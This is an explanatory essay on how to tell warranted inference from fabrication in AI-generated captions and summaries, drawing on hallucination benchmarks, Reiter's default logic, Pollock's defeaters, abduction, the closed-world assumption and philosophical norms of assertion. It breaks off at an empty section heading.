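# Where warranted inference ends and fabrication begins in machine descriptions

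## What a description can say beyond its source

A machine description is text that an AI model writes about a source such as an image, a recording or a document. Common kinds include photo captions, meeting summaries and digests of case files. Most come from large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to continue a passage with likely words, or from vision-language models, which do the same with an image as part of the input. Both often add things that the source does not show. Some additions are conclusions that any sensible reader would draw, while others are inventions, which researchers usually call hallucinations. The boundary between the two is hard to place, and trained annotators disagree about it.

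Two invented cases show the difficulty. In a photograph, a woman faces the camera from behind an office desk. She is visible from the chest up, and the frame ends at the desk's edge. Is she sitting? In a memo, a manager cancels a supplier's contract without giving a reason. Along with the memo, the source includes a dated newspaper article that criticised the supplier two days earlier. Why did the manager cancel?

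A sentence about either source can have one of five grades of support. An observed sentence reports what can be seen, heard or read directly in the source. An entailed sentence reports something the source does not state but that must be true if the source is accurate. A default inference is a conclusion from what is normally the case, which a careful reader withdraws if contrary evidence turns up. A merely possible sentence is consistent with the source, but nothing in the source favours it. A contradicted sentence cannot be true if the source is accurate.

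| Grade of support | Photograph | Memo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | A woman is behind a desk. | The manager cancelled the supplier's contract. |
| Entailed | At least one person was in the office. | The cancellation came after the article. |
| Default inference | She is sitting. | The manager cancelled because of the article. |
| Merely possible | She is wearing running shoes. | The manager had found a cheaper supplier. |
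| Contradicted | She is standing in front of the desk. | In the memo, the manager blames the article. |

Default inferences can be strong or weak. The one about the woman relies on how people use office desks, and the one about the manager relies on how companies react to bad press. The sentence about the manager arguably belongs a row lower, among the mere possibilities. Either inference can meet a defeater, which is information that removes its support or supports the opposite. For example, a second photograph might show that the desk is at standing height, or an email from the week before the article might show that the manager had already decided.

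The memo column also shows that a small change in wording can move a careless summary from one grade to the next. "After the article" follows from two dates. "Because of the article" is a guess about a person's reasons, and "the manager blames the article in the memo" is false, since the memo contains no reason.

### Other ways to grade support

Researchers have built several scales of this kind, and they do not all measure the same thing. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate a sentence, given some context, as very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible or impossible. For example, if Sam bought a new clock, the clock very likely runs. This scale measures likelihood, and a sentence can be likely even when the source offers little support for it. "The woman is breathing" would be rated very likely, but almost nothing about this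 particular photograph would account for the rating.

Zhang and colleagues also quote a loose definition of entailment from earlier language-processing contests, under which a text entails a sentence if a typical reader would infer that the sentence is most likely true. "She is sitting" might count as entailed by that standard. The table above uses the word in logicians' strict sense, so a single case in which the woman is standing is enough to exclude the sentence from the second row.

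A common scheme for images has only three labels. In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), a dataset of pictures paired with sentences, "entailment" means that the image holds enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true, "contradiction" means that it holds enough to conclude that the sentence is false, and "neutral" covers everything else. *VEglue* (2024) gives a neutral example in which the picture contains a girl and a boy and the sentence says that they are waiting for their father. The running shoes would be neutral too. Whether "She is sitting" is also neutral depends on how much evidence is enough, which the definition does not specify.

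The same dataset shows that a sentence's grade depends on the source it is judged against. The dataset was made by taking sentences that people had labelled against written captions and replacing the captions with the pictures they described. The pictures often settled questions that the captions had left open, and about 31% of the neutral labels were wrong in a sample of 171. A second check of 150 gave 30.6%.

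The most exact scheme comes from work on summaries. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write D for the document, E for outside knowledge of the world and s for a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". Leaving aside sentences without factual content and sentences with several readings, the classes are:

- Explicitly supported: D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
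- Implicitly supported: D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent.
- Out-dependent: D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.
- Fabricated: D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not imply it.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ not-s.

In one example, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. The summary's claim is out-dependent because readers can check it only if they know what the jacket means. Of 2,044 sentences, mostly by models from 2024 and 2025, annotators found 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 9% out-dependent and 12% fabricated.

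Default inferences fit badly into this scheme. People behind office desks usually sit, but this common knowledge and the photograph together do not imply that this woman is sitting, because "usually" allows exceptions. Under the formula, "She is sitting" is therefore fabricated, like the running shoes. The verbal definition beside the formula requires only that outside knowledge "support" a sentence, not imply it, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that difference. An annotator who followed the verbal definition could accept "She is sitting".

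### Faithful and factual

The word "hallucination" can refer to a sentence that is unfaithful, because the source doesn't support it, or to one that is not factual, because it is false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of model-written summaries that experts checked by hand, illustrates the difference with a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that repeated this claim would be faithful but false. The model's summary, "water is odorless", is factual, but *FaithBench* still counts it as a hallucination because the model's job was to report the passage.

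*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the history that partly explains how "hallucination" came to cover both. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. It was then applied to summaries, where it meant content that the document didn't support. When people began asking models questions with no document attached, its meaning widened to include false statements in general.

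Researchers use "hallucination" both for false statements and for statements that aren't grounded in a model's training data or prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper led from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, though they mention the other definition. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) insist on that other definition in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta. In one of their examples, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, applies the word to both factually incorrect text and text inconsistent with the given context, while a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026 lists tests for "factual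 hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" separately. For image descriptions, *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) similarly separates conflict with the picture from conflict with established knowledge.

Calling a claim "grounded" requires specifying what it is grounded in. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures claims against training data, so a correct claim that appears anywhere in that data is not a hallucination, even if the article under evaluation lacks it. Someone checking a summary against its article would need to count that claim as a hallucination. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes, the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

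Liu and colleagues want every test to specify its reference world, meaning whatever counts as the truth for the task, along with what the model can see of that world and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown. In the memo example, "The manager cancelled because of the article" is unknown if the reference world is the two documents. If the reference world is the manager's actual reasons, the sentence is true or false, but nobody can tell which from the documents alone.

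Researchers disagree about whether an unverifiable claim is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it makes a false claim, so a claim whose truth is unknown does not automatically qualify. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked annotators to mark errors in answers about images and told them to treat factual claims that nobody could verify from the image as hallucinations. If a photograph doesn't show whether a woman is sitting, "She is sitting" is a hallucination under that instruction but may not be one under Liu and colleagues' definition.

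The test by support is more useful for descriptions. Suppose a model captions the photograph "a woman in running shoes at her desk", and she really is wearing running shoes. The caption is true, but her feet are not visible in the photograph, and the model might have written the same words had she been in sandals. This is fabrication, which means stating something as observed or supported when the source gives no adequate support. It requires neither an intention to deceive nor a false statement. A guessed birthday is also fabricated, even if it is correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that for each person there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that guesses will sometimes give the right date, but it has no better basis for that answer than for a wrong one.

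In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The summarization systems tested are long obsolete, so these rates mean little now. Some additions were true. For example, an article about the London mayoral race never gave the year of the election, but both the journalist's own summary and a model's correctly supplied "2016". Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they were factual and improved the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

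### Why a ban on inference fails

A model cannot describe a photograph without inference, so a rule that it write only what it observes fails on the first row of the table. A photograph is a grid of coloured points. Anyone who writes "a woman is behind a desk" has already taken one patch of colour for a face, the face for a woman's, and a flat brown shape for a desk rather than a shop counter.

People also represent the hidden parts of things they see, such as the stretches of a cat behind a picket fence, as Nanay (2018) discusses in *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*. The brain does this within 100 to 200 milliseconds, in early visual areas, which Nanay takes as evidence that it happens before anything like a considered belief. It happens with nearly every object, since solid things hide their own backs. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* adds that infinitely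 many completions fit the same visible fragments.

The completion can be wrong. Nanay recalls a joke from the film comedy *Top Secret*, in which the hero crawls through mud and comes face to face with a pair of Nazi boots. The frame cuts off everything above them until the camera zooms out and shows that they are empty. Viewers had imagined an officer because boots like that usually have one in them. A describer who fills in the lower half of the woman at the desk makes a similar inference, but one that is more likely to be right.

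Descriptions of text also rely on knowledge from outside the source. Ding and colleagues leave knowledge of language out of E and treat it as part of every document, because without it nobody could check even a paraphrase. For other kinds of knowledge, the line between inference and fabrication depends on the reader. In *FaithBench*, annotators could call a hallucination "benign" if common sense or world knowledge supported it and a reader would accept it. They applied that label when a summary called *Finding Dory* a film, although the passage only named its directors and screenwriters. Another passage, dated February 2020, reported 77,984 confirmed cases across the provinces of China and in other countries. A summary called them cases "of the disease", which the annotators labelled "unwanted" because it did not follow with certainty. Few readers in 2020 would have questioned this addition,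 and it is hard to see why it was treated differently from calling *Finding Dory* a film.

The annotators also had difficulty agreeing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.748 on the clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted", but only 0.58 when "questionable" was treated as a separate class. The cases were deliberately hard, and in the first round, when the annotators worked alone, agreement could be as low as 0.

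Even an "observed" sentence therefore contains some interpretation. A workable definition limits this to interpretation that competent viewers or readers share and would give up only if they came to doubt the source itself. The woman and the desk meet this definition, but her posture does not, because a viewer can trust the photograph completely and still wonder about it.

### Three decisions

If a describer cannot avoid some inference, it helps to separate drawing a conclusion from publishing it. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) applies this separation to vision-language models, which can give a claim a high probability because similar claims are common in captions, even when the image offers little evidence for it. The method compares how likely the model finds the claim when given the image and when given an input with no visual information. If the image makes "She is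 sitting" more likely, it provides some evidence for the claim, though not necessarily enough to justify it. The result helps determine whether the claim enters the description, but does not change the model's word-by-word probabilities.

Any describer must make three decisions. One is whether to draw the inference. That depends on whether what is normally true of people at desks, or of managers after bad press, holds for this woman and this manager, and on whether anything in the source defeats the inference. Rules for default reasoning govern this decision.

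Another question is whether to state the conclusion. A describer may be nearly sure that the woman is sitting and still leave it out, because the reader asked only who is in the picture or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Describing the memo carries more risk, since a sentence about motive can harm the manager or the supplier, and a reader may assume the manager wrote it.

A describer can mark an inference with a hedge. Readers will take "She is sitting" for something visible in the picture, whereas "She is probably sitting" lets them know that the describer inferred it. Liu and colleagues insist that anyone checking a text treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and Mickus and colleagues told their annotators not to count phrases such as "it looks like" as hallucinations. But a hedge cannot justify a bad inference such as "She is probably wearing running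 shoes" when the photograph gives no reason to believe it.

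## How default reasoning reaches facts nobody observed

The photograph supports "She is sitting" but does not entail it, because a woman can stand behind a desk. A describer therefore cannot deduce it from the photograph alone. Adding the premise that everyone behind an office desk sits could make the deduction valid, but that premise is false.

A more careful premise would be that everyone behind an office desk sits unless the desk is at standing height, the person is about to leave or has knelt to look for a pen, or some other exception applies. That may be true, but the describer can't use it here, because they would have to prove that none of the exceptions holds, and the lower half of the woman is outside the frame. Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes the same problem with birds. If the rule is that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and the rest, nobody can conclude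 that Tweety the bird flies without first proving that Tweety is not one of the exceptions.

Deduction also offers no way to retract a conclusion, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes non-monotonic logics, which lack this property, as a family of formal logics for conclusions that a reasoner may retract on learning more. "She is sitting" is such a conclusion, since a second photograph could overturn it without casting doubt on the first.

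### Reiter's default rule

The pattern that Reiter wanted to capture is "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume..." A default rule puts it into symbols:

γ : θ / τ

Here γ is the prerequisite, θ the justification and τ the conclusion. Anyone who believes γ, and whose beliefs do not rule out θ, may also believe τ. "Justification" is a confusing name, because θ is not evidence for τ. It is only something that must remain possible. With w for the woman, the rule for the photograph is:

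BehindOfficeDesk(w) : Sitting(w) / Sitting(w)

The photograph shows her behind an office desk, which satisfies the prerequisite. Nothing in it implies that she is not sitting, so the justification also holds, and the describer may conclude that she is sitting. Running shoes are just as consistent with the photograph, but no sensible rule leads from being behind a desk to wearing them, so there is no prerequisite or justification to check.

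The consistency check has to cover what can be deduced as well as what is stated. In one of Reiter's examples, a travel program fills in Palo Alto as a person's home town unless it can deduce another. If the program also contains the rule that people live where their employer is, it has to check the employer's address even when the home-town field is empty, because the answer might follow from that address. Likewise, when the woman's legs are out of frame, a describer has to check whether the rest of the image implies her posture. If a colleague of the same height is standing next to her and their heads are level, she is standing too. Reiter adds that in general no algorithm can always establish that a statement is *not* deducible, so a working system may have to use an approximate check.

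A default theory combines firm facts with default rules. An extension of the theory is a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given those facts and rules. It contains the firm facts, everything that follows deductively from its own members, and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite it contains and whose justification it does not contradict. It contains nothing without such support. Each justification must be consistent with the whole extension, not just the initial facts, so a conclusion drawn late can disqualify a rule applied early. The theory for the photograph, with one fact and one rule, has a single extension, in which the woman is sitting.

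Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, recommends treating such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A travel consultant who has planned a trip from Palo Alto and then learns that the traveller starts in Los Angeles must redo the first leg, and perhaps the last, but can keep the hotel in between. To know which parts to redo, the consultant needs a record of what depended on the assumption. Similarly, a describer who has inferred that the woman is sitting might add that the desk hides her chair. If the describer withdraws the claim that she is sitting, the claim about the chair must be withdrawn too, but a finished caption contains no record of that dependence.

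### Undercutting and rebutting

Suppose a catalogue of standing desks hangs on the wall behind the woman. It makes it less safe to infer from her desk that she is sitting, but it does not show that she is standing, since people also sit at adjustable desks. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls such information an undercutting defeater. It weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion without giving a reason to think the conclusion false. A caption that reads "She stood all day" is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe the opposite.

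Defeaters can themselves meet defeaters. In Pollock's example, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that they are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, a reliable acquaintance, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white, but he has removed the reason to think otherwise, and the original conclusion stands again. In the photograph, a correction to the caption does only part of this work, because the catalogue is still on the wall:

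| Evidence, added step by step | Effect | Warranted conclusion about posture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman is behind an office desk. | The default applies. | Sitting |
| A standing-desk catalogue hangs on the wall. | It undercuts the default. | None |
| The caption reads "She stood all day." | It supports the opposite. | Standing |
| A correction assigns the caption to another picture. | It undercuts the caption. | None |

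The desk rule as written above would miss the catalogue. Its only test is whether "She is sitting" remains possible, and a catalogue does not exclude that. The exception has to go into the justification:

BehindOfficeDesk(w) : Sitting(w) and not Adjustable(desk) / Sitting(w)

If the catalogue and a separate default together support the belief that the desk is adjustable, that belief enters the extension and blocks the rule. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, introduced rules of this form, which they call semi-normal, to handle defaults that interfere with one another. They did so reluctantly, because a theory with semi-normal rules may have no extension. Such rules are also harder to write, because the writer has to think of exceptions like adjustable desks in advance.

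### When defaults conflict

Rebuttal works in both directions. Without the catalogue, the woman's place behind the desk would be a reason to doubt the caption, just as the caption is a reason to doubt that she was sitting. In Pollock's example, a listener in a windowless room hears from Jones that it is raining outside and from Smith that it is not. If the two are equally reliable, the listener should form no belief about the weather, but if Jones is far more reliable, the listener should believe him. A caption about this particular woman is normally better evidence than the habits of office workers, so it should outweigh them. But Pollock had no settled method for weighing reasons of unequal strength, and had come to reject the one he proposed in 1995.

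The standard example of a tie is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so the two defaults produce two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. A credulous reasoner may accept any conclusion that appears in at least one extension. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them, and so has no view on Nixon's pacifism. The same kind of tie occurs if the woman at the desk is pointing at a chart on the wall, since people at desks usually sit and people presenting charts usually stand. A skeptical describer leaves her posture out. A credulous one may choose either posture, but the caption can state only one, and its reader cannot tell that the other had equal support.

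Some conclusions hold whichever way the tie is broken. If doves and hawks both tend to be politically active, Nixon is probably politically active whether he is a dove or a hawk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John Horty's view that such "floating" conclusions are acceptable when the value of drawing conclusions outweighs the harm from errors, and best avoided when errors would do serious harm. This test depends on how the reader will use the description, not only on logic.

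Other conflicts can be resolved by preferring the more specific rule. Birds typically fly and penguins typically do not, but every penguin is a bird, so the penguin rule takes precedence. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, includes this preference in his definition of default reasoning, which is reasoning with general knowledge that we want to use only when nothing more specific applies. Reiter and Criscuolo instead write the exception into the general rule. In their example, adults are typically employed and full-time students typically are not, so an adult who is a full-time student should count as not employed. For the photograph, a sign reading "Hotel reception" would bring in a more specific default if receptionists at that type of desk usually stand. Specificity doesn't help with Nixon, because Quakers are not a subclass of Republicans, nor Republicans of Quakers.

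Something that is an exception in one respect may still be typical in others. Penguins do not fly, but they do have wings, and a logic that can no longer infer the wings because penguins are exceptional birds has what logicians call the drowning problem. One proposed remedy is to ask which properties are causally connected. If the caption is right that the woman stood all day, we can no longer infer that she has a chair under her, but we have no reason to stop believing that she works in the office.

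Chains of defaults need similar care. Reiter and Criscuolo point out that we should not conclude that high-school dropouts are typically employed just because dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed. The same mistake can produce a false caption. Tourists who pose behind a famous politician's desk typically sit at it, and people who sit at a desk typically work there, but a caption saying that the tourists work there would be wrong.

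### Explaining the memo

The desk rule lets a reader infer what normally goes with a situation. Giving the manager's reason in a summary instead requires inferring the cause of an event. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. Someone who sees wet streets may infer that it has rained, then withdraw the inference after remembering that it is street-cleaning day and noticing that the roofs are dry. Abduction is therefore non-monotonic too, but it is less well defined than default logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people use abduction constantly, in daily life and in science, but they still dispute its exact form and whether it is a good way to reason.

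In the memo case, the facts to explain are the cancellation and its date, two days after the critical article. Alarm at the article would explain both, so it is a better explanation than a cheaper supplier, which would leave the date as a coincidence. But if the article complained of late deliveries, and the manager had been waiting for those deliveries too, the supplier's failings could have caused both the article and the cancellation. The manager might then have acted in the same week without reading the article. This explanation fits the documents about as well as the first.

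Defeaters also apply to the claim "because of the article". An email showing that the decision came first would rebut it. A calendar showing that the company reviews all its supplier contracts on the date of the memo would undercut it, because the review could explain the timing without the article. The manager might still have acted on the article at the review, but the dates would be poor evidence of that.

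The describer may also never think of the true explanation. Drawing up a list of explanations is a separate step from choosing the best one, and the best of a poor list may not deserve belief. This is known as the bad lot objection. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, notes that Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher whose work gave rise to the term "abduction", did not mention a *best* explanation. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection defeats only badly formulated versions of the method. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* defends the objection against those who dismiss it as confused, and recommends reformulating the method to meet it. For the memo, the two positions lead to much the same advice. The list comes from two documents, and the real reason may lie in a telephone call that neither records. Before the describer accepts the best explanation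 on that list, it must also be good in its own right, and there must be some reason to think the list is nearly complete. The article passes neither test, so the describer can report the sequence of events in the summary but has no basis for choosing a cause.

### Normal or merely frequent

Reiter and Criscuolo distinguish two meanings of "most". "Most voters prefer Jimmy Carter" only reports a majority, so it doesn't justify assuming that Maureen, a voter, prefers him. "Most birds fly" also describes what a normal bird is like, and only this second meaning supports a default. Their test is to substitute "typically". "Typically birds fly" sounds right, while "Typically voters prefer Carter" does not. The desk rule passes because people build ordinary office desks and chairs for sitting. If 70% of the firm's staff drove to work, that count alone would not support "She drove to work" as a default.

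Pollock allows more inference from statistics. He accepts the statistical syllogism, which lets us conclude, subject to defeat, that something is a B if it is an A and any given A is very likely to be a B. A bare majority of voters would not be enough to support such a conclusion, but a 95% share might be. Lottery tickets cause trouble for the rule because each one is almost certain to lose. They apparently cause trouble for default logics too, as Neufeld and Horton (2013) report in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*.

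A rule about what is normal is also an unreliable guide when its exceptions are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that "Birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless. Anyone who described birds by that rule would then be wrong every time. A describer needs a rule whose exceptions are rare among the cases at hand. The describer also needs to check that what seems "normal" for a group of people is not just a stereotype, as it is in some photo captions.

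### Which class she belongs to

The statistical syllogism begins with "This is an A", but the woman belongs to many groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people photographed behind office desks are sitting, compared with 60% in offices with adjustable desks and 35% of people posing for a company portrait at an adjustable desk. All three figures could be correct, and the woman could belong to all three groups. The describer's confidence that she is sitting would be 90%, 60% or 35%, depending on which group the describer uses. Statisticians call this group the reference class.

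Under the specificity rule, a describer uses the narrowest class that fits. But narrow classes contain few recorded cases, and the narrowest contains only this woman in this photograph, about whom there are no statistics. The rule also can't be used to choose between two classes that overlap when neither contains the other, as with Quakers and Republicans. A describer can reasonably use the narrowest class with decent evidence, but how much evidence is enough is a matter of judgement. Two careful describers can disagree about the woman's posture because they placed her in different classes, even if neither misread the picture.

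### What silence proves

A traveller who finds no direct flight in an airline's schedule concludes that there is none. The traveller is relying on what *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it does not follow from the database. Under the open-world assumption, the statement is unknown. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database lists a as teaching students A and B, b as teaching B, and c as teaching C. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B, but under the open-world assumption the database doesn't establish this of anyone.

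The closed-world assumption saves a lot of space, since an airline would otherwise have to list every pair of cities it does not connect. But Reiter warns that it presumes total knowledge of the subject. It can even produce contradictions. Suppose a file records that the company dropped the supplier over price or over quality, but not which. Neither reason can be inferred individually from the file, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record that one of them is true.

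Descriptions seldom have a complete source. The photograph shows no shoes because it ends at the woman's chest, so it is no evidence that she is barefoot. Absence counts as evidence only when the source would probably have contained the fact had it been true. The computer scientist Robert Moore's example is a man who infers that he has no sister, because if he had one he would know. The strength of such evidence depends on a ratio:

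P(silence if the fact is false) / P(silence if the fact is true)

For the missing sister the ratio is very large, because a man who has a sister almost always knows it. For the shoes it is 1, which is no evidence, since the frame would exclude them either way. The ratio for the memo's silence about the article is also close to 1 if the manager never gives reasons in memos. If the memo listed three reasons and left out the article, the omission would be weak evidence, because a manager embarrassed by bad press might also leave it out.

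### Ten likely details

Each inference in a description may be sound and the description as a whole still probably wrong. Suppose a caption contains ten inferred details, each 90% likely to be true, and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the chances of the others. The probability that all ten are true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The caption therefore has about a 65% chance of containing at least one error, and on average it contains one. With five such details, the chance that all are true is 59%, and with seven it is below half. For a 90% chance that all ten are true, each would need to be about 99% likely.

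Real details are rarely independent. The claims that the woman is sitting, that there is a chair under her and that her knees are bent will mostly be true or false together, so adding the chair and the knees makes the caption only slightly less likely to be true. If all ten details failed in exactly the same cases, the whole caption would be 90% likely. If each detail failed in a different tenth of cases, some detail would be wrong every time. So if we know only that each detail is 90% likely, the probability that the whole caption is true could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

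Default logic does not account for this loss. An extension contains everything that follows from its members, so if ten defaults each add a detail, the extension also contains the conjunction of all ten, with the same standing as any one of them. Pollock regards this as a merit. If justification behaved like probability, a hundred independent premises, each justified to degree 0.99, would have a joint degree of only 0.37. A pollster who had carefully recorded 100 answers could then never be justified in reporting that 79 people preferred one product, which Pollock finds absurd. He also objects that a reasoner with 300 beliefs would have to store about 10⁹⁰ conditional probabilities, although statistical models avoid storing most of them by treating many facts as independent.

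The philosopher Henry Kyburg accepted the consequence that Pollock rejects, and called the habit of freely joining likely statements "conjunctivitis". Pollock's case is strongest for the pollster, whose report would be nearly right even if one answer were wrong. It is weaker for a caption, where one false detail can mislead a reader who needs only that detail. A reader who wants to know only whether the woman is sitting runs a 10% risk of error, but copying all ten independent details into a personnel file will more often than not record something false.

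## Why high probability may not be enough to assert something

Bruce holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. A friend who knows only how many tickets there were tells him, "Your ticket has lost." This is almost certainly true, and much more likely to be true than "She is sitting" is of the woman in the photograph, but it seems wrong to say. Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, notes that Bruce would naturally assume the friend had inside information or had heard the result. If he learned that the friend had only considered the odds, he might well think the friend should have kept quiet.

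The flat statement "Your ticket has lost" seems as wrong with ten million tickets as with a thousand, while "Your ticket has almost certainly lost" is acceptable in both cases. A describer who states as fact whatever passes some level of probability is therefore doing what Bruce's friend did.

### Knowledge or reasonable belief

The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains the lottery case with the rule that one must assert something (put it forward as true) only if one knows it. Bruce's friend doesn't know that the ticket has lost, so the friend breaks the rule.

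The rule also explains why "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds absurd, even though it could easily be true. Write P for "It's raining" and K for "I know that". To assert the sentence properly, the speaker would have to know all of it:

K(P and not-KP) → KP and K(not-KP) → KP and not-KP

The last step holds because whatever someone knows is true. The result is a contradiction, so nobody can know the whole sentence. Listeners also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", even when the speaker has not mentioned knowledge. If the speaker then says only "Probably", listeners normally take this as a retreat to a weaker claim, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*.

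But the rule that one must assert only what one knows is strict. Suppose a walker sees a dog disguised as a sheep and says, "There's a sheep in that meadow." By chance, a real sheep is grazing there, out of sight behind a hill. The walker did not know that there was a sheep in the meadow, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. Jennifer Lackey and Igor Douven therefore defend weaker rules. Lackey lets people assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, and Douven lets them assert what is "rationally credible" for them. Smith defends a similar rule, that one must assert only what one justifiably believes.

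The weaker rules appear to permit "Your ticket has lost", since the odds make the belief look reasonable. Smith replies that the odds justify only the belief that the ticket has *very probably* lost. A justified belief usually falls short of knowledge because something is hidden from the believer, like the disguise on the dog. Nobody could aim to be in the walker's position, because anyone who disguised the dog and hid the sheep would know that there was a sheep. In the lottery, nothing is hidden. The friend can tell in advance that the odds will not yield knowledge, so believing on that basis isn't even an attempt to know. Douven reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If we could justifiably believe of each ticket that it lost, and could freely combine justified beliefs, we could justifiably believe that every ticket lost, although one must have won.

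Smith also offers an explanation for why people say "You don't know that." Suppose someone claims that a couch is red. The reply "There's a red light shining on that couch" undermines the claim only if they judged the colour by looking, not if they read it in a catalogue. "You don't know that", if they accept it, undermines the claim whatever their grounds were, so the challenger doesn't have to guess them.

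The knowledge rule and the justified-belief rule differ over blame. A speaker who learns about the red light should say "I take it back", but it is less clear that they should add "I should never have said that", as the knowledge rule implies. Smith sees an advantage for the justified-belief rule in how people retract assertions, and the distinction between retracting a claim and admitting fault suits descriptions well. If someone had doctored the photograph of the woman without leaving a trace, a describer would have to withdraw the caption but would hardly deserve criticism for writing it.

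Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that both rules are too demanding. For example, when Miriam buys one of 2,000 lottery tickets instead of saving for retirement, a colleague can reasonably tell her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" It also sounds fine for a man to say "He'll bring Indian" when he is only 55% confident about which takeaway his guest will choose. They think speakers should say what they believe, where a belief is a best guess that trades accuracy against informativeness. They suggest that the sentence about the rain sounds absurd because a separate norm requires speakers to act as if certain while making an assertion, though they admit they do not know why such a norm would exist.

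Most of their examples are about the future, which everyone knows is uncertain. They accept that standards for assertion vary with context and are lower for predictions. A caption calls for a strict standard because its reader assumes that the describer has looked at the picture and is reporting what it shows.

### Evidence about this case in particular

Courts face a version of the same problem. Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* describes a rodeo whose organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, although only 300 paid. They issued no tickets, so nobody can produce a stub. The organisers sue John, who was in the audience. The probability that he didn't pay is 70%, and a civil claim officially requires only more than 50%, but courts routinely reject claims like this one. If a police officer testified to having seen John climb the fence, the organisers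 would win, even though Blome-Tillmann puts the probability that he didn't pay at roughly the same level. If the seat count were enough, the organisers could win against everyone in the audience, including the 300 who paid.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that the seat count lacks a causal link to what John did. Her example is a road accident caused by an unidentified taxi in a town where Red Cab runs six of the ten taxis. That share has no bearing on how this accident came about. Thomson calls evidence that does have a causal link individualized. A witness's report that the taxi looked red qualifies, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers earlier that evening would also count, since it would explain why one of them was weaving across the road.

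Numbers can be individualized evidence too. If the racial make-up of a firm's staff differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant. Thomson also concedes that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic. In her view, individualized evidence provides something like a guarantee, so a speaker who turns out to be right isn't merely lucky. She imagines Alfred telling Bert, who holds five of 100 lottery tickets, "I know you are going to lose", and advising him to throw them away. When Bert finds out that Alfred considered only the odds, he has an equal right to complain whether he wins or loses.

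In the photograph example, the share of office workers who sit at their desks plays the same role as Red Cab's share of taxis. But suppose the top of a chair shows behind the woman's shoulders and her elbows rest on the desk. Her sitting would explain the position of her elbows. A describer who notices this has more justification for writing "She is sitting" than one who relies on the habits of office workers, even if both put the probability at 95%.

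Thomson's account has trouble with honest mistakes. If the officer confused John with another man, John never climbed the fence, so his climbing it did not cause the testimony. A court that believed the officer would then have lacked individualized evidence without doing anything wrong. Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, objects that the causal account leaves no room for wrongful convictions that are nobody's fault. Thomson has a partial answer, since she requires people only to be "more or less sure" that they have a guarantee, but a court still needs to know what entitles it to be sure.

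### When a mistake would need explaining

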